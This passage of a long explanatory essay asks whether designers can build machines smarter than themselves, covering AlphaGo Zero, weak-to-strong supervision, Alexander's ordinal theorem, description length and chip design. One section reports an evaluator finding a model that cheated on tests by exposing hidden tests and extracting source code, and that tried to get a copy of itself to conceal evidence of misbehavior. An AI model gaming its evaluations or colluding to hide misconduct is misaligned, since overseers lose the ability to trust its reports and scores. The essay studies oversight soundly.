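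Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent", and he regarded its victory as a human achievement by the IBM team. That is a reasonable description of the kind of mind Deep Blue had, but he concedes that a team of people who could not beat him built a machine that did. Its speed was not essential to the result. Yudkowsky and Rogstad note in *Deep Blue* that modern programs play much better chess with much less computing power.

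Go resisted this approach for longer, because a player has many more moves to choose from and nobody could write a good rule for scoring positions. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had started by learning from records of human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. During the match, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, drew attention to games that looked even to human players but that the machine went on to win. He added that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game partly undermined this observation. To the extent that it held, the experts watching could not have reliably scored the program's play halfway through a game. They didn't need to, because anyone who knows the rules can count the points at the end.

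*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games and began by playing at random. Its neural network takes a position as input and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in training, the program used the network to guide a search of 1,600 simulated continuations. The search usually picked a better move than the network alone would have. Training then adjusted the network so that its probabilities came closer to the results of the search, and its estimate closer to who had actually won. The improved network made later searches better, which gave it better moves to learn from.

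AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play that many. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. A later version, AlphaGo Master, had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A larger AlphaGo Zero network trained for 40 days beat Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Zero's matches were against other programs, so they are only indirect evidence that it was superhuman, but the scores would be hard to explain otherwise.

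One comparison in the same work comes close to a direct test of Yudkowsky's argument. The researchers trained a similar network to imitate the moves of human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned by practicing against a scoring signal, was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

People still wrote the rules of Go into the program, designed the network and the search, and decided how training would adjust the network to match the search. The program learned everything else it knew about Go from the games.

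### Whether anything new came out

Samuel would have objected to that wording. In *Some moral and technical consequences of automation*, published in May 1960, Wiener used learning draughts programs as evidence. He entirely rejected a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He wrote that after some hours of practice these machines were markedly better than the person who had programmed them, although they were still clumsy in the endgame. He also saw originality in their tactics and in the weights they learned. He concluded that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them dangerous as well as effective.

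Samuel replied in the journal *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces part of his reply, which defends the belief that Wiener had rejected. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, barring malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

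The two disagreed less about the program than about what "put in" means, which helps explain how Samuel could write this after his program had outplayed him. He had put in the rules of draughts and a procedure for adjusting weights, and everything the program did afterward followed from these and from the games it played. But he had not put in the final weights, and he didn't know what they would be. AlphaGo Zero is an even clearer case because it learned without human opponents or human games. The rules of Go determine which moves win, so in one sense its makers put in every good move when they put in the rules. But people had played by those rules for well over two thousand years without finding many of those moves. Samuel's principle is true if "put in" covers everything that follows from what the programmer wrote, but a machine can then still be far better than its maker. His own program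 shows that the principle is false if "put in" covers only what the programmer knew or could have worked out.

That distinction also refines Ashby's account, in which the extra information comes from the environment. A machine that learns from the weather or the economy receives facts its designer never had, while one that plays board games against itself mostly works out the consequences of facts its designer already knew. Both kinds of learning can let a machine surpass its designer, but only the first requires anything from outside the computer.

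Wiener's view of originality was not unusual at the time. In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a history of early pattern recognition research, Mendon-Plasek finds that people often justified machine learning by its apparent capacity for originality. Wiener had been more doubtful a few years earlier. In a 1952 paper that Samuel (1981) discusses in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Wiener thought machines too limited to pose any danger of their own. They could only embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel would make a similar argument against him in 1960. In 1981, Samuel thought that Wiener had mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones in 1952 and had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation.

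Samuel considered those later fears largely unjustified. But Wiener's 1960 warning applied even to machines without a will. He granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine does. He worried that they might understand it too late because the machine works so much faster than they do, just as a driver might notice a wall too late to stop. Samuel's point that the intentions are ultimately the programmer's does not answer this, since a programmer can also be too slow to stop a machine carrying out his own instructions.

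### When checking is easier than finding

Games are unusually convenient for a learning machine because the computer can score every attempt itself. Much other work has no final score but does have answers that are easy to check. Take the number 8051, which is the product of two primes. Someone who looks for them by trying the primes in order, starting with 2, has to do 22 divisions before reaching 83. Someone who is told that 8051 = 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. (There is also a shortcut. 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals 83 × 97, but you have to notice it.)

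The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them widens as the numbers grow. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of one processor core running for about 2,700 years. A laptop can check their answer in a fraction of a second. Nobody has proved that factoring has to be this hard, but no known method for ordinary computers makes it easy. A person who couldn't find the factors in a lifetime can still tell with certainty whether a machine has found them, and can use that check to score the machine's attempts.

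Some claims about an answer are harder to check. The deputy head can look through a timetable and see that no teacher is in two rooms at once, but to check that no other timetable would have given the pupils fewer free periods, she might have to search through the alternatives. In chess, a player can easily see that a move gives checkmate, but checking that a quiet opening move is the best one is about as hard as finding it. So a machine can use quick checks to find acceptable answers, but showing that an answer is the best possible usually requires a proof.

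Mathematical proofs can be easy to check if someone writes them out in enough detail. In Lean, a programming language made for this, the author states a theorem and writes every step of its proof in formal notation, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. The program doesn't need to be able to find the proof, and the check is the same whether the proof came from a professor or from a machine that made many failed attempts first.

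In October 2026 OpenAI used this kind of checking on a large scale. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released, many of them with proofs in Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reported the company's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Those manuscripts still need human readers. A mathematician who spent two weeks on each of 722 papers would need almost 28 years to read them all. When a machine produces mathematics faster than people can read it, they can't yet rely on the unread results unless something other than a reader can check them.

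Formal checking is also limited, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem as the author wrote it in Lean, which may not be the theorem people had in mind. A small slip in a definition can make the formal version of a famous open problem trivial to prove. Someone who understands the subject has to compare the two statements, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. Lean also doesn't show whether a theorem was worth proving.

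### Supervising work that nobody can check

Some questions, such as whether a proposed economic policy is wise, can't be settled by a score or a proof. If people grade a machine's answers to such questions, they will sometimes reward answers that are wrong in ways they can't see, and the machine might learn to be no better than its graders. Human judgments would then limit the machine in the same way that human moves limit Yudkowsky's table of recorded moves.

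In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI wanted to study this before any machine was smarter than the people supervising it, so they used a weak model in place of the people. They first trained a small language model on questions with correct answers. The small model then answered new questions, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those answers. They also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could have done without the mistakes.

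They measured success by how much of the gap the student closed. If the weak teacher scores 60 percent, the large model with correct answers scores 90 percent, and the student scores 75 percent, then it has recovered half the gap:

(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. A student that only imitated its teacher would have recovered none of it. Changing the training so that the student could keep its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed typically raised the figure to nearly 80 percent. But when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the student usually recovered only about 10 percent.

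The student, GPT-4, could outdo its teacher because it had already learned from an enormous quantity of text, including much that was relevant to the questions. The weak teacher's answers mainly showed it which task to do. Similarly, a child who gets some sums wrong can still show an accountant what the homework is about, and the accountant won't copy the mistakes.

It is less clear that the method would work when people are the weak teachers. People already knew the right answers to the experiment's tasks, and the large model may have read similar answers in training, but nobody has written down the answers to questions beyond human ability. The researchers also warned that a future model might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because it will have read so much human writing. The experiment shows that a student can exceed its teacher, which was the point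 in dispute, but not that it can exceed everyone whose writing it learned from.

Later work gives less reason for confidence when the supervisor is much weaker than the model it supervises. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) had language models play games in which one side tries to catch the other doing something wrong. They rated ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead can expect about 91 percent of the points. They then estimated how often a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model, would succeed over a total gap of 400 points. The chain would succeed about 52 percent of the time in debates, where the overseer judges an argument, but only about 10 percent of the time at finding a flaw deliberately hidden in computer code. These figures come from curves fitted to games, not from supervising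 real work, but they suggest that how far a weak supervisor can be trusted depends heavily on the task.

### When the score is wrong

Even when a computer can score a task, practice is only as good as the scoring. One reader of *Building Something Smarter* asked what would happen if the programmers didn't know the rules of chess and had a machine learn them from watching games. It might get nearly everything right but miss a rule that rarely comes up, such as the pawn capture called *en passant*. The reader asked when anyone should bet their life that the machine had learned every rule. Wiener had described a worse case in *Some moral and technical consequences of automation*. No one can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine could learn to win on points while sacrificing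 everything the country cared about, including its own survival.

Even in programming, where a computer can run a programmer's tests to see whether a machine's code works, the machine can cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, could not get a reliable score for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using forbidden methods as cheating, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one case the model put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

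The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, at 11.3 hours the model would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the long tasks most useful to METR for measuring a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time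 work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its own view was that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, and it based this on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend. It also thought that the wording of the tasks and prompts could affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not purely a fact about the model. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

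Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work, but the resulting figure of 11.3 hours could still be wrong. It is too low if the model could have done honestly the tasks it cheated on, and too high if METR missed some of the cheating. This ambiguity is more serious in training, where the score also decides which behavior the procedure strengthens. If a program passes its tests by reading the answers and nobody notices, the loop that made AlphaGo Zero better at Go will make that program better at reading the answers. Go avoided this problem because winning under the rules of the game was exactly what the researchers wanted the program to do.

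Penalizing cheating during training makes the monitoring part of the score, and the monitoring can be flawed too. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had not trained the model on how its written reasoning looked, since that kind of training encourages a model to hide what it is doing. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell an honest model from one that hides its cheating well, and an ordinary evaluation before release does not provide that access.

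## Proofs that a designer cannot build something smarter, and what they assume

AlphaGo Zero can presumably beat everyone who worked on it at Go, so no sound proof can show that machines never outperform their designers at anything. A few mathematicians have nevertheless proved results that seem to support the old intuition that designers cannot build something smarter than themselves. The mathematics is correct, but the theorems are about idealized agents and are hard to apply to real designers and machines, because they usually ignore how long it takes to work something out.

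Samuel Alexander (2019) made the most direct of these arguments in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*. He argued that a designer who knows a machine's code, and knows that the machine believes only true things, must be more intelligent than the machine. He measured intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. After all the whole numbers comes ω (omega), then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on without end. But a sequence of ordinals in which each is smaller than the one before must eventually stop.

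### Ordinals as small programs

Alexander introduces ordinals through short computer programs that print other programs.

| Program | What it prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | nothing | 0 |
| P₁ | P₀ | 1 |
| P₂ | P₁ | 2 |
| a loop | P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, forever | ω |
| one more program | the loop | ω + 1 |

An ordinal program is a program that prints only ordinal programs. Its ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of everything it prints. P₀ qualifies because it prints nothing, and the others build on it. A program that prints a copy of itself doesn't qualify, because its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

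Someone could continue by hand to ω + 2 and ω + 3, but a new loop that starts from the program for ω jumps to ω·2, and a loop that writes such loops reaches ω². This process never ends, because a program that printed every ordinal program would itself be an ordinal program and would have to print itself, which no ordinal program can do. Alexander conjectured, without proving it, that each new jump takes strictly more intelligence than the one before. If so, how far an agent can get is some measure of its creativity and its ability to generalize. He compared this measure to an IQ score, which ranks people even though intelligence probably has no single scale.

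The agents in his theorem know only true things, know everything that follows from what they know, and have unlimited time to list it. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it knows to be ordinal programs. An agent that knew only P₀, P₁ and P₂ to be ordinal programs would have level 3. To find the level of a real machine, Alexander imagined ordering it to list every program it knows to be an ordinal program, cutting off its sensory input, and letting it run forever. He allowed that a machine might deliberately disobey and answer that 1 = 0, and he assigned levels only to machines that follow the order.

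### The theorem

Agent A totally endorses agent B if A knows B's code and knows that everything B knows is true. Alexander proved that A then always has a higher level than B. The proof resembles the children's game of naming the largest number, in which a player who knows what the other will say can win by adding one.

1. Imagine that B spends eternity listing every program it knows to be an ordinal program.
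2. A knows B's code, so A can write a program, P, that prints exactly the same list.
3. A knows that B is right about everything on the list, so A knows that P prints only ordinal programs.
4. P is therefore an ordinal program too, and A knows that it is.
5. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than everything on the list, which is B's level.
6. A's level is greater than the ordinal of every program that A knows to be an ordinal program, and P is one of these. So A's level is greater than B's.

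It follows that there can't be an endless series of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because their levels would have to keep getting smaller forever, which is impossible. This result doesn't involve intelligence, so it holds even if levels measure nothing interesting. But it doesn't set a maximum length for the series. The arithmetic allows an agent of level ω to endorse one of level one billion, which could be followed by a billion more.

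The step from the theorem to real design is informal. A designer presumably knows its machine's code. If it wants the machine to be intelligent, it will make sure that the machine believes no mathematical falsehoods. The designer then totally endorses the machine and must have the higher level. Alexander found that the logician Kurt Gödel had anticipated this idea, holding that a creator "necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". Samuel's principle that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in is much the same, and it is true of these idealized designers because they know everything that follows from what they wrote.

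Alexander offered this as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, not as a disproof of one. It doesn't support sophiesdad's argument, because the theorem applies equally to machines as designers. If it means that a person can't design a smarter machine, then neither can the "around human" machine that sophiesdad expected to take over the design work.

The theorem still holds if the designer picks one of several machines at random and doesn't know which, a case considered in a follow-up paper, *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020). If the designer knows that the chosen machine is truthful, it must know that they all are, since it might have picked any of them. By the theorem, all of them are then less intelligent than the designer. A machine that rewrites itself faces the same limit, because the new version counts as a machine that the old one designed.

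### Two designers who keep secrets

The theorem has an exception for collaborators. Suppose two agents design a machine together, and each writes part of the code and hides it from the other. Neither knows the whole code, so neither totally endorses the machine, even if they trust each other enough to trust the result. Alexander claimed only that the theorem doesn't rule out such a machine having a higher level than both of them, and he didn't construct one that does.

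The title of his follow-up refers to the Knight-Darwin Law, a principle in biology that no line of organisms can go on forever with a single parent in every generation. Alexander argued that, likewise, no line of truthful machines can go on forever if each has a lone designer who knows its code and knows that it is truthful, so several designers must occasionally make one together.

Alexander's exception depends on secrecy, which makes it different from the suggestion in the 2008 exchange that "a bunch of humans" might succeed where one would fail. A group can usually do more than one person because its members have more time and knowledge between them. But if a thousand engineers can all read the whole code and all know that the machine is truthful, then each of them totally endorses it, and by the theorem each has a higher level than the machine. The theorem does not rule out a smarter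 machine built by two engineers who hide their halves of the code from each other. Real teams divide up code because nobody has time to read it all, but the agents in the theorem have unlimited time, so dividing the work makes no difference unless somebody conceals part of it.

Even secrecy may not be enough. If a single agent designed both collaborators, it might be able to predict what each would write and deduce that the result would be truthful. Alexander points out that the new machine would then still be less intelligent than that agent.

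### Whether real designers meet the assumptions

The theorem's measure of intelligence does not include speed. An idealized agent that knows the rules of chess knows the best move in every position, because the best moves follow from the rules. By this standard, Deep Blue's programmers already knew every move it would play. Alexander accepts that a machine ranked below its designer on this measure may be faster and better at solving problems, perhaps so much faster that the designer could never keep up by simulating it. So his result does not rule out a machine that beats its designers at every task anyone could finish in a lifetime.

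Published replies to the argument are hard to find, apart from Alexander's own answers to objections he expected. One objection was that simulating the machine might take the designer too much computation. He answered that the designer can write a general program that simulates any agent, paste in the machine's code, and reason about the result without ever running it. That is enough for the proof, but it also shows how little the designer has to contribute. P is a name for "whatever my machine would come up with", and the designer gets its higher level by citing the machine's work. In the same way, a child can win the number game by saying "whatever my opponent says, plus one", even if the child can't count that high.

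The makers of a trained network know its code in the sense the theorem requires, even though nobody understands that code. They have a file containing every number in the network, and with unlimited time they could use it to work out everything the network would ever output. But they don't know that the network is truthful, and language models do make mathematical mistakes. A network that wrongly identifies even one ordinal program has no level, so the theorem doesn't rank it above or below its makers.

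The theorem could apply to a network joined to a proof checker. Suppose a system announces only theorems whose proofs Lean has confirmed. Idealized people who know the system's code, and know that Lean never confirms a falsehood, totally endorse the system and have a higher level than it does. They know something the system can't establish, because a consistent proof system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. But the system might still prove in one night a conjecture that a mathematician has worked on for thirty years, so having a higher level doesn't mean being better at proving theorems.

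A machine may also keep learning after its designer has finished. Alexander replied that at any moment the machine has made only finitely many observations, so we can tell the designer all of them before comparing the two. But the designer then has information he lacked when he built the machine. The locksmith knows as much as his machine once someone tells him which of his 1,024 keys opened the door, but the machine had to find that out first.

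The designer would also have to believe what the machine has learned. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent accepts a very large ordinal because a mathematics professor it trusts vouched for it. A second agent may know this and still not accept the ordinal, because it doesn't trust the first agent's judgment. A designer in the second agent's position doesn't totally endorse its machine. If the professor is right, the machine may have a higher level than the designer.

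### Building a machine without being able to vouch for it

Alexander also expected the objection that a machine can print a copy of itself, which would be as intelligent as the original. He agreed that it can, but said it can't know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would know both its own code and its own truthfulness, which the logician William Reinhardt had shown to be impossible for an idealized machine. This reply weakens his case, because a lone designer can then avoid the theorem without any collaborator, just by not being certain that the new machine is truthful.

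A designer can use that uncertainty to build something better than a copy of itself. Suppose a truthful machine, X, knows its own code but not its own truthfulness. It builds Y, which knows everything X knows and also assumes that X is truthful. The assumption is correct, so Y is truthful. Y also knows X's code, so Y totally endorses X, and by Alexander's own theorem Y has the higher level. X builds Y alone and knows every line of its code. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a sufficiently expressive system constructs a stronger one that escapes some of the first system's limitations but has others of its own.

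So the theorem limits which machines a designer can vouch for, not which ones it can build. But Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. In a passage that *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* quotes, Schmidhuber accepted that such a machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power. If X followed this rule and could not prove that Y would be an improvement, it would never build Y.

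*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that there is no perfect test for improvements. Any program that reaches a verdict on every proposed change will sometimes accept one that isn't an improvement or reject one that is. The proof uses a change whose behavior depends on the verdict, so that it is bad if the program accepts it and good if the program rejects it. A program can avoid this difficulty if the proposals come from a known, finite list and each test has a fixed limit, because it can then try them all, but the guarantee covers only the scores on those tests. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about general ability. A machine with limited resources can improve on tasks it has seen, but it can't itself certify how its successor will do on all the tasks it hasn't seen.

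A designer that insists on certainty may therefore fall behind one that accepts good test results. This weakens Alexander's suggestion, in his follow-up, that people might improve safety by limiting the variety of AGIs (artificial general intelligences). He reasoned that a single AGI with no others to work with could reproduce only to a limited extent, but that holds only if the AGI refuses to build anything it can't vouch for.

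### Description length

A different argument starts from the amount of information in a machine. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million digits of π have a short description because a few lines of code can calculate them, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

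Write K for description length. If a program *p* takes an input *x* and outputs *y*, then

K(*y*) ≤ K(*p*) + K(*x*) + *c*

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the program, the input or the output. The program and its input together already describe the output, and *c* covers the few instructions needed to run one on the other. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* includes the principle in a list of basic properties, with the comment that transforming an object does not increase its information content.

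If a designer is treated as a program and everything it has learned as the input, any machine it designs can be only slightly more complex than the designer and its experience together. Tossing coins can make the machine's description longer, but it won't reliably add information about anything in particular. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, no deterministic procedure can increase the information that one string contains about another by more than a constant. *Algorithmic Statistics* adds that a randomized procedure can do so only with negligible probability. These results are a precise form of Bigelow's objection that Ashby's noise adds no information.

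None of this limits skill, because a short program can be extremely good at something. A few pages of code can hold the rules of chess and an instruction to follow every possible line of play to its end, then work backward to the move that guarantees the best result. That program plays perfectly if it has enough time. If players had 30 possible moves on each of 80 turns, it would have to follow about 10¹¹⁸ lines. Deep Blue had a much longer description, which included a library of openings and hand-set weights, and it made mistakes, but it could choose a move within the time limit.

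Training can also make a program far more skillful while adding almost nothing to its description length. AlphaGo Zero's network contains millions of numbers, but in principle a computer could recalculate them all from the training program and the random choices made during training. Three days of calculation turned a network that played at random into one that won 100 games to none, and if the random choices came from a short seed, its description length hardly increased.

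The bound also includes the input, which can be far larger than anything the designer has seen. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in fifty years, while companies train large language models on trillions. So the bound doesn't even rule out a machine more complex than its designers.

A model that learns only from its own output receives no new input. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that such training alone can't drive an intelligence explosion. A model that reproduces its own output exactly doesn't change, and one that trains on a limited sample of it may drift or lose variety. The argument doesn't apply to models that run experiments and receive measurements from the world. It also doesn't apply to models that play formal games against themselves, because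 the rules stay the same however the model plays, so AlphaGo Zero is not a counterexample.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a machine can improve itself repeatedly from the claim that it can do so without limit. The first claim is enough to show that a machine can become smarter than its designers, provided the improvement continues until it surpasses them.

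### Why powerful predictors must be complex

One kind of ability does require a long description. In the 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg proved this for programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A program has learned a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. Legg showed that a program able to learn every sequence with a description length up to *n* must itself have a description length of roughly *n* or more.

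For any predictor of binary sequences, we can build a sequence it always gets wrong by repeatedly asking for its next guess and writing the opposite digit. This sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because "run this predictor and write the opposite" fully describes it. So every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that succeeds on every simple sequence can't be simple.

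Together with the description-length bound, this means that a designer with no outside input can't write a predictor that learns every sequence up to a complexity far above the designer's own. But a simple predictor can still learn many sequences that are much more complex than it is. For example, a million random digits followed by endless 0s has a very long description, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will always be right once the random part is over.

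The sequences that need a complex predictor are almost impossible to compute. Legg described a single short predictor that learns every sequence some program can generate, even if that program takes almost 2ⁿ steps to reach the *n*th digit. For the 300th digit, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. His predictor is the counterpart of the exhaustive chess program. It runs all programs up to a certain length, discards those whose output doesn't match the digits so far, and copies the next digit from the first one left. Nobody could use it, because by the 50th digit it may need about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. But it shows that a short predictor can learn any sequence that a real computer could keep producing.

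Legg also found that nobody can prove that a predictor learns all sequences up to a given complexity once that complexity is high enough, even if the predictor does learn them. This holds in any consistent formal system that can express the claim. He estimated that the limit is a complexity on the order of 1,000, which is not high for a computer program. A designer might therefore have such a predictor working and be unable to prove how good it is. Legg concluded that at some point the development of very general predictors has to become mainly experimental.

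### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann faced a mechanical version of the same intuition in the late 1940s. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. Any machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus instructions for assembling it, so the product should always be simpler than its maker. But living things reproduce without getting simpler, and many have become more elaborate through evolution. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann wanted to design machines whose abilities could grow each time they reproduced, until they could solve difficult problems.

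Von Neumann's solution was to keep the machine separate from its description. He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts and carrying a tape. One unit, the constructor, builds whatever the tape describes. A second unit copies the tape. A control unit has the tape copied, starts the constructor, and attaches the copy to the product. If the tape describes these three units, the machine builds another like itself. If the tape also describes a fourth unit, D, the product includes D. The product then has more parts than the machine that built it and can do whatever D does, which the first machine could not.

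This doesn't break the description-length bound, because the description of D was on the tape from the start. But what von Neumann called "complication", or "the potentiality to do things", has grown. He pointed to mutation as a source of new descriptions. A random change to the part of the tape that describes D gives the offspring a different D, which it passes on. Most random changes would ruin the machine, so the process also needs something like Ashby's selection to remove the failures.

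Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make machines at least as complex as themselves, in a process that can become "explosive". He had no exact definition of complication, so he could only guess that the threshold was in the millions of parts, if the parts were of one or two dozen simple kinds. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later made the idea more precise by giving each machine a "generation rank". This rank usually falls from parent to offspring, but only machines that meet a threshold can have offspring that reproduce as well as they do.

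In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose that language models face a similar threshold. Because no single number measures a model's complexity, they define the threshold as the ability to form an adequate description of its own workings and use it to make changes, as von Neumann's machine uses its tape. They found no evidence that current models can do this fully. They also note that most attempts at self-improvement without outside help level off quickly, and that even the most sophisticated systems rely on external benchmarks and criteria written by people.

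Zhang and colleagues present the threshold as a hypothesis, and it applies only to machines that improve themselves unaided. Engineers can already read and change a model's code, choose its training data and test the result, so a model that can't describe its own workings can still improve with their help.

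## What one person can design without other people's tools

Someone could follow all of these proofs and still be unable to design a computer chip. A modern chip has more parts than one person could arrange in a lifetime, and designing one takes more knowledge than one person could learn. This is why the commenter in the 2008 exchange used the microprocessor to argue that a claim about unaided humans is true but uninformative.

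In January 2026 Nvidia announced Rubin, a processor for AI. It has 336 billion transistors, the microscopic switches that do a chip's work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Its predecessor, Blackwell, had 208 billion, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026). Rubin is a graphics processor, not a microprocessor in the usual sense, but GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* gives a figure of 227 billion transistors that seems to be for Vera, Nvidia's new microprocessor.

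A designer who placed one transistor a second without stopping would need more than 10,000 years to finish Rubin. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors and would take 38 minutes at that rate. A few engineers designed it, drawing much of it by hand. The comparison exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because large parts of a modern chip are copies of the same circuits. But one of those circuits can be far bigger than the whole 4004, and engineers now leave most of the detail to software.

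### What chip-design software does

The engineers first describe the chip's logic in a language such as Verilog. In one line, they might specify that the chip adds two 32-bit numbers and stores the sum at the next tick of its clock. A synthesis program turns that line into a network of logic gates, small circuits that each do something simple, such as output a 1 when both inputs are 1. Many different networks can add correctly. The simplest passes each carry to the next digit, so the last digit may depend on 31 carries made one after another. Others work out the carries in groups, which is faster but takes more gates. The engineers specify how fast the adder has to be, and the program looks for a small network that is fast enough.

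Another program then places the gates and routes the wires between them. With millions of gates, it can't try every arrangement, so it starts with a rough one and keeps moving gates to shorten the wires. It then runs the wires through a stack of metal layers so that no two touch by mistake.

Programs also do most of the checking. One adds up the delays along each path to see whether every signal arrives before the next tick. Another compares the layout with the factory's rules, such as how close together two wires can be. Others test whether the logic does what the engineers intended, but they can't try every case. Two 64-bit numbers can form about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs, so a machine that tested a billion multiplications a second would need about 10²² years. Engineers instead test a sample and use programs that prove some properties for all inputs. Mistakes still get through. In 1994 Intel's Pentium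 chip turned out to divide some numbers wrongly because a table inside it lacked five entries, and replacing the chips cost the company $475 million.

If a machine's designer is whoever determines the features that make it perform as it does, people and software design a modern chip together. People choose the chip's overall plan and decide how fast it must be, while software makes nearly all of the individual choices. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding describes human ingenuity as just one component in a large system of advanced tools. He adds that programs in this system already do calculations no human could, so superhuman abilities are already helping to build more of their kind.

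Chip companies seldom reveal how many people worked on a particular chip. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees at the end of its financial year in January 2025, according to its annual report, with around three-quarters of them in research and development. Many of them did not work on Rubin, but the total also leaves out everyone at the companies that write the design software, at TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures Nvidia's processors, and at the firms that build TSMC's machines.

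### Pencils and toasters

Much simpler products depend on just as wide a spread of knowledge. *I, Pencil* (Read, 1958) is narrated by an ordinary pencil, which claims that nobody on earth knows how to make one. Its cedar came from California and Oregon, its graphite from Ceylon, and the pumice in its eraser from Italy. Millions of people contributed, including the growers of the loggers' coffee, and none of them, not even the president of the pencil company, knew more than a tiny part of the whole.

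The knowledge can stay divided among many people because a tool lets others use what its makers knew without learning it. A logger can use a saw without knowing how to make steel. An engineer who types a plus sign into Verilog benefits from decades of research on adding circuits and may never have read any of it.

Read was arguing for free markets, and he stressed that no "master mind" directs the work. That fits a pencil better than a chip, whose maker plans the design in detail, even though nobody plans the whole economy behind it. Read also counts contributors so broadly, including even coffee growers, that by his standard nobody has ever made a sandwich alone either. We therefore learn little about pencils in particular from his claim that no individual can make one.

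In 2009 Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, took apart a £3.94 toaster and found 404 parts, made from at least 36 materials (Usborne, 2009, *How to make a toaster*). To find out how far one person could get, he then set out to make his own from raw materials, doing everything himself.

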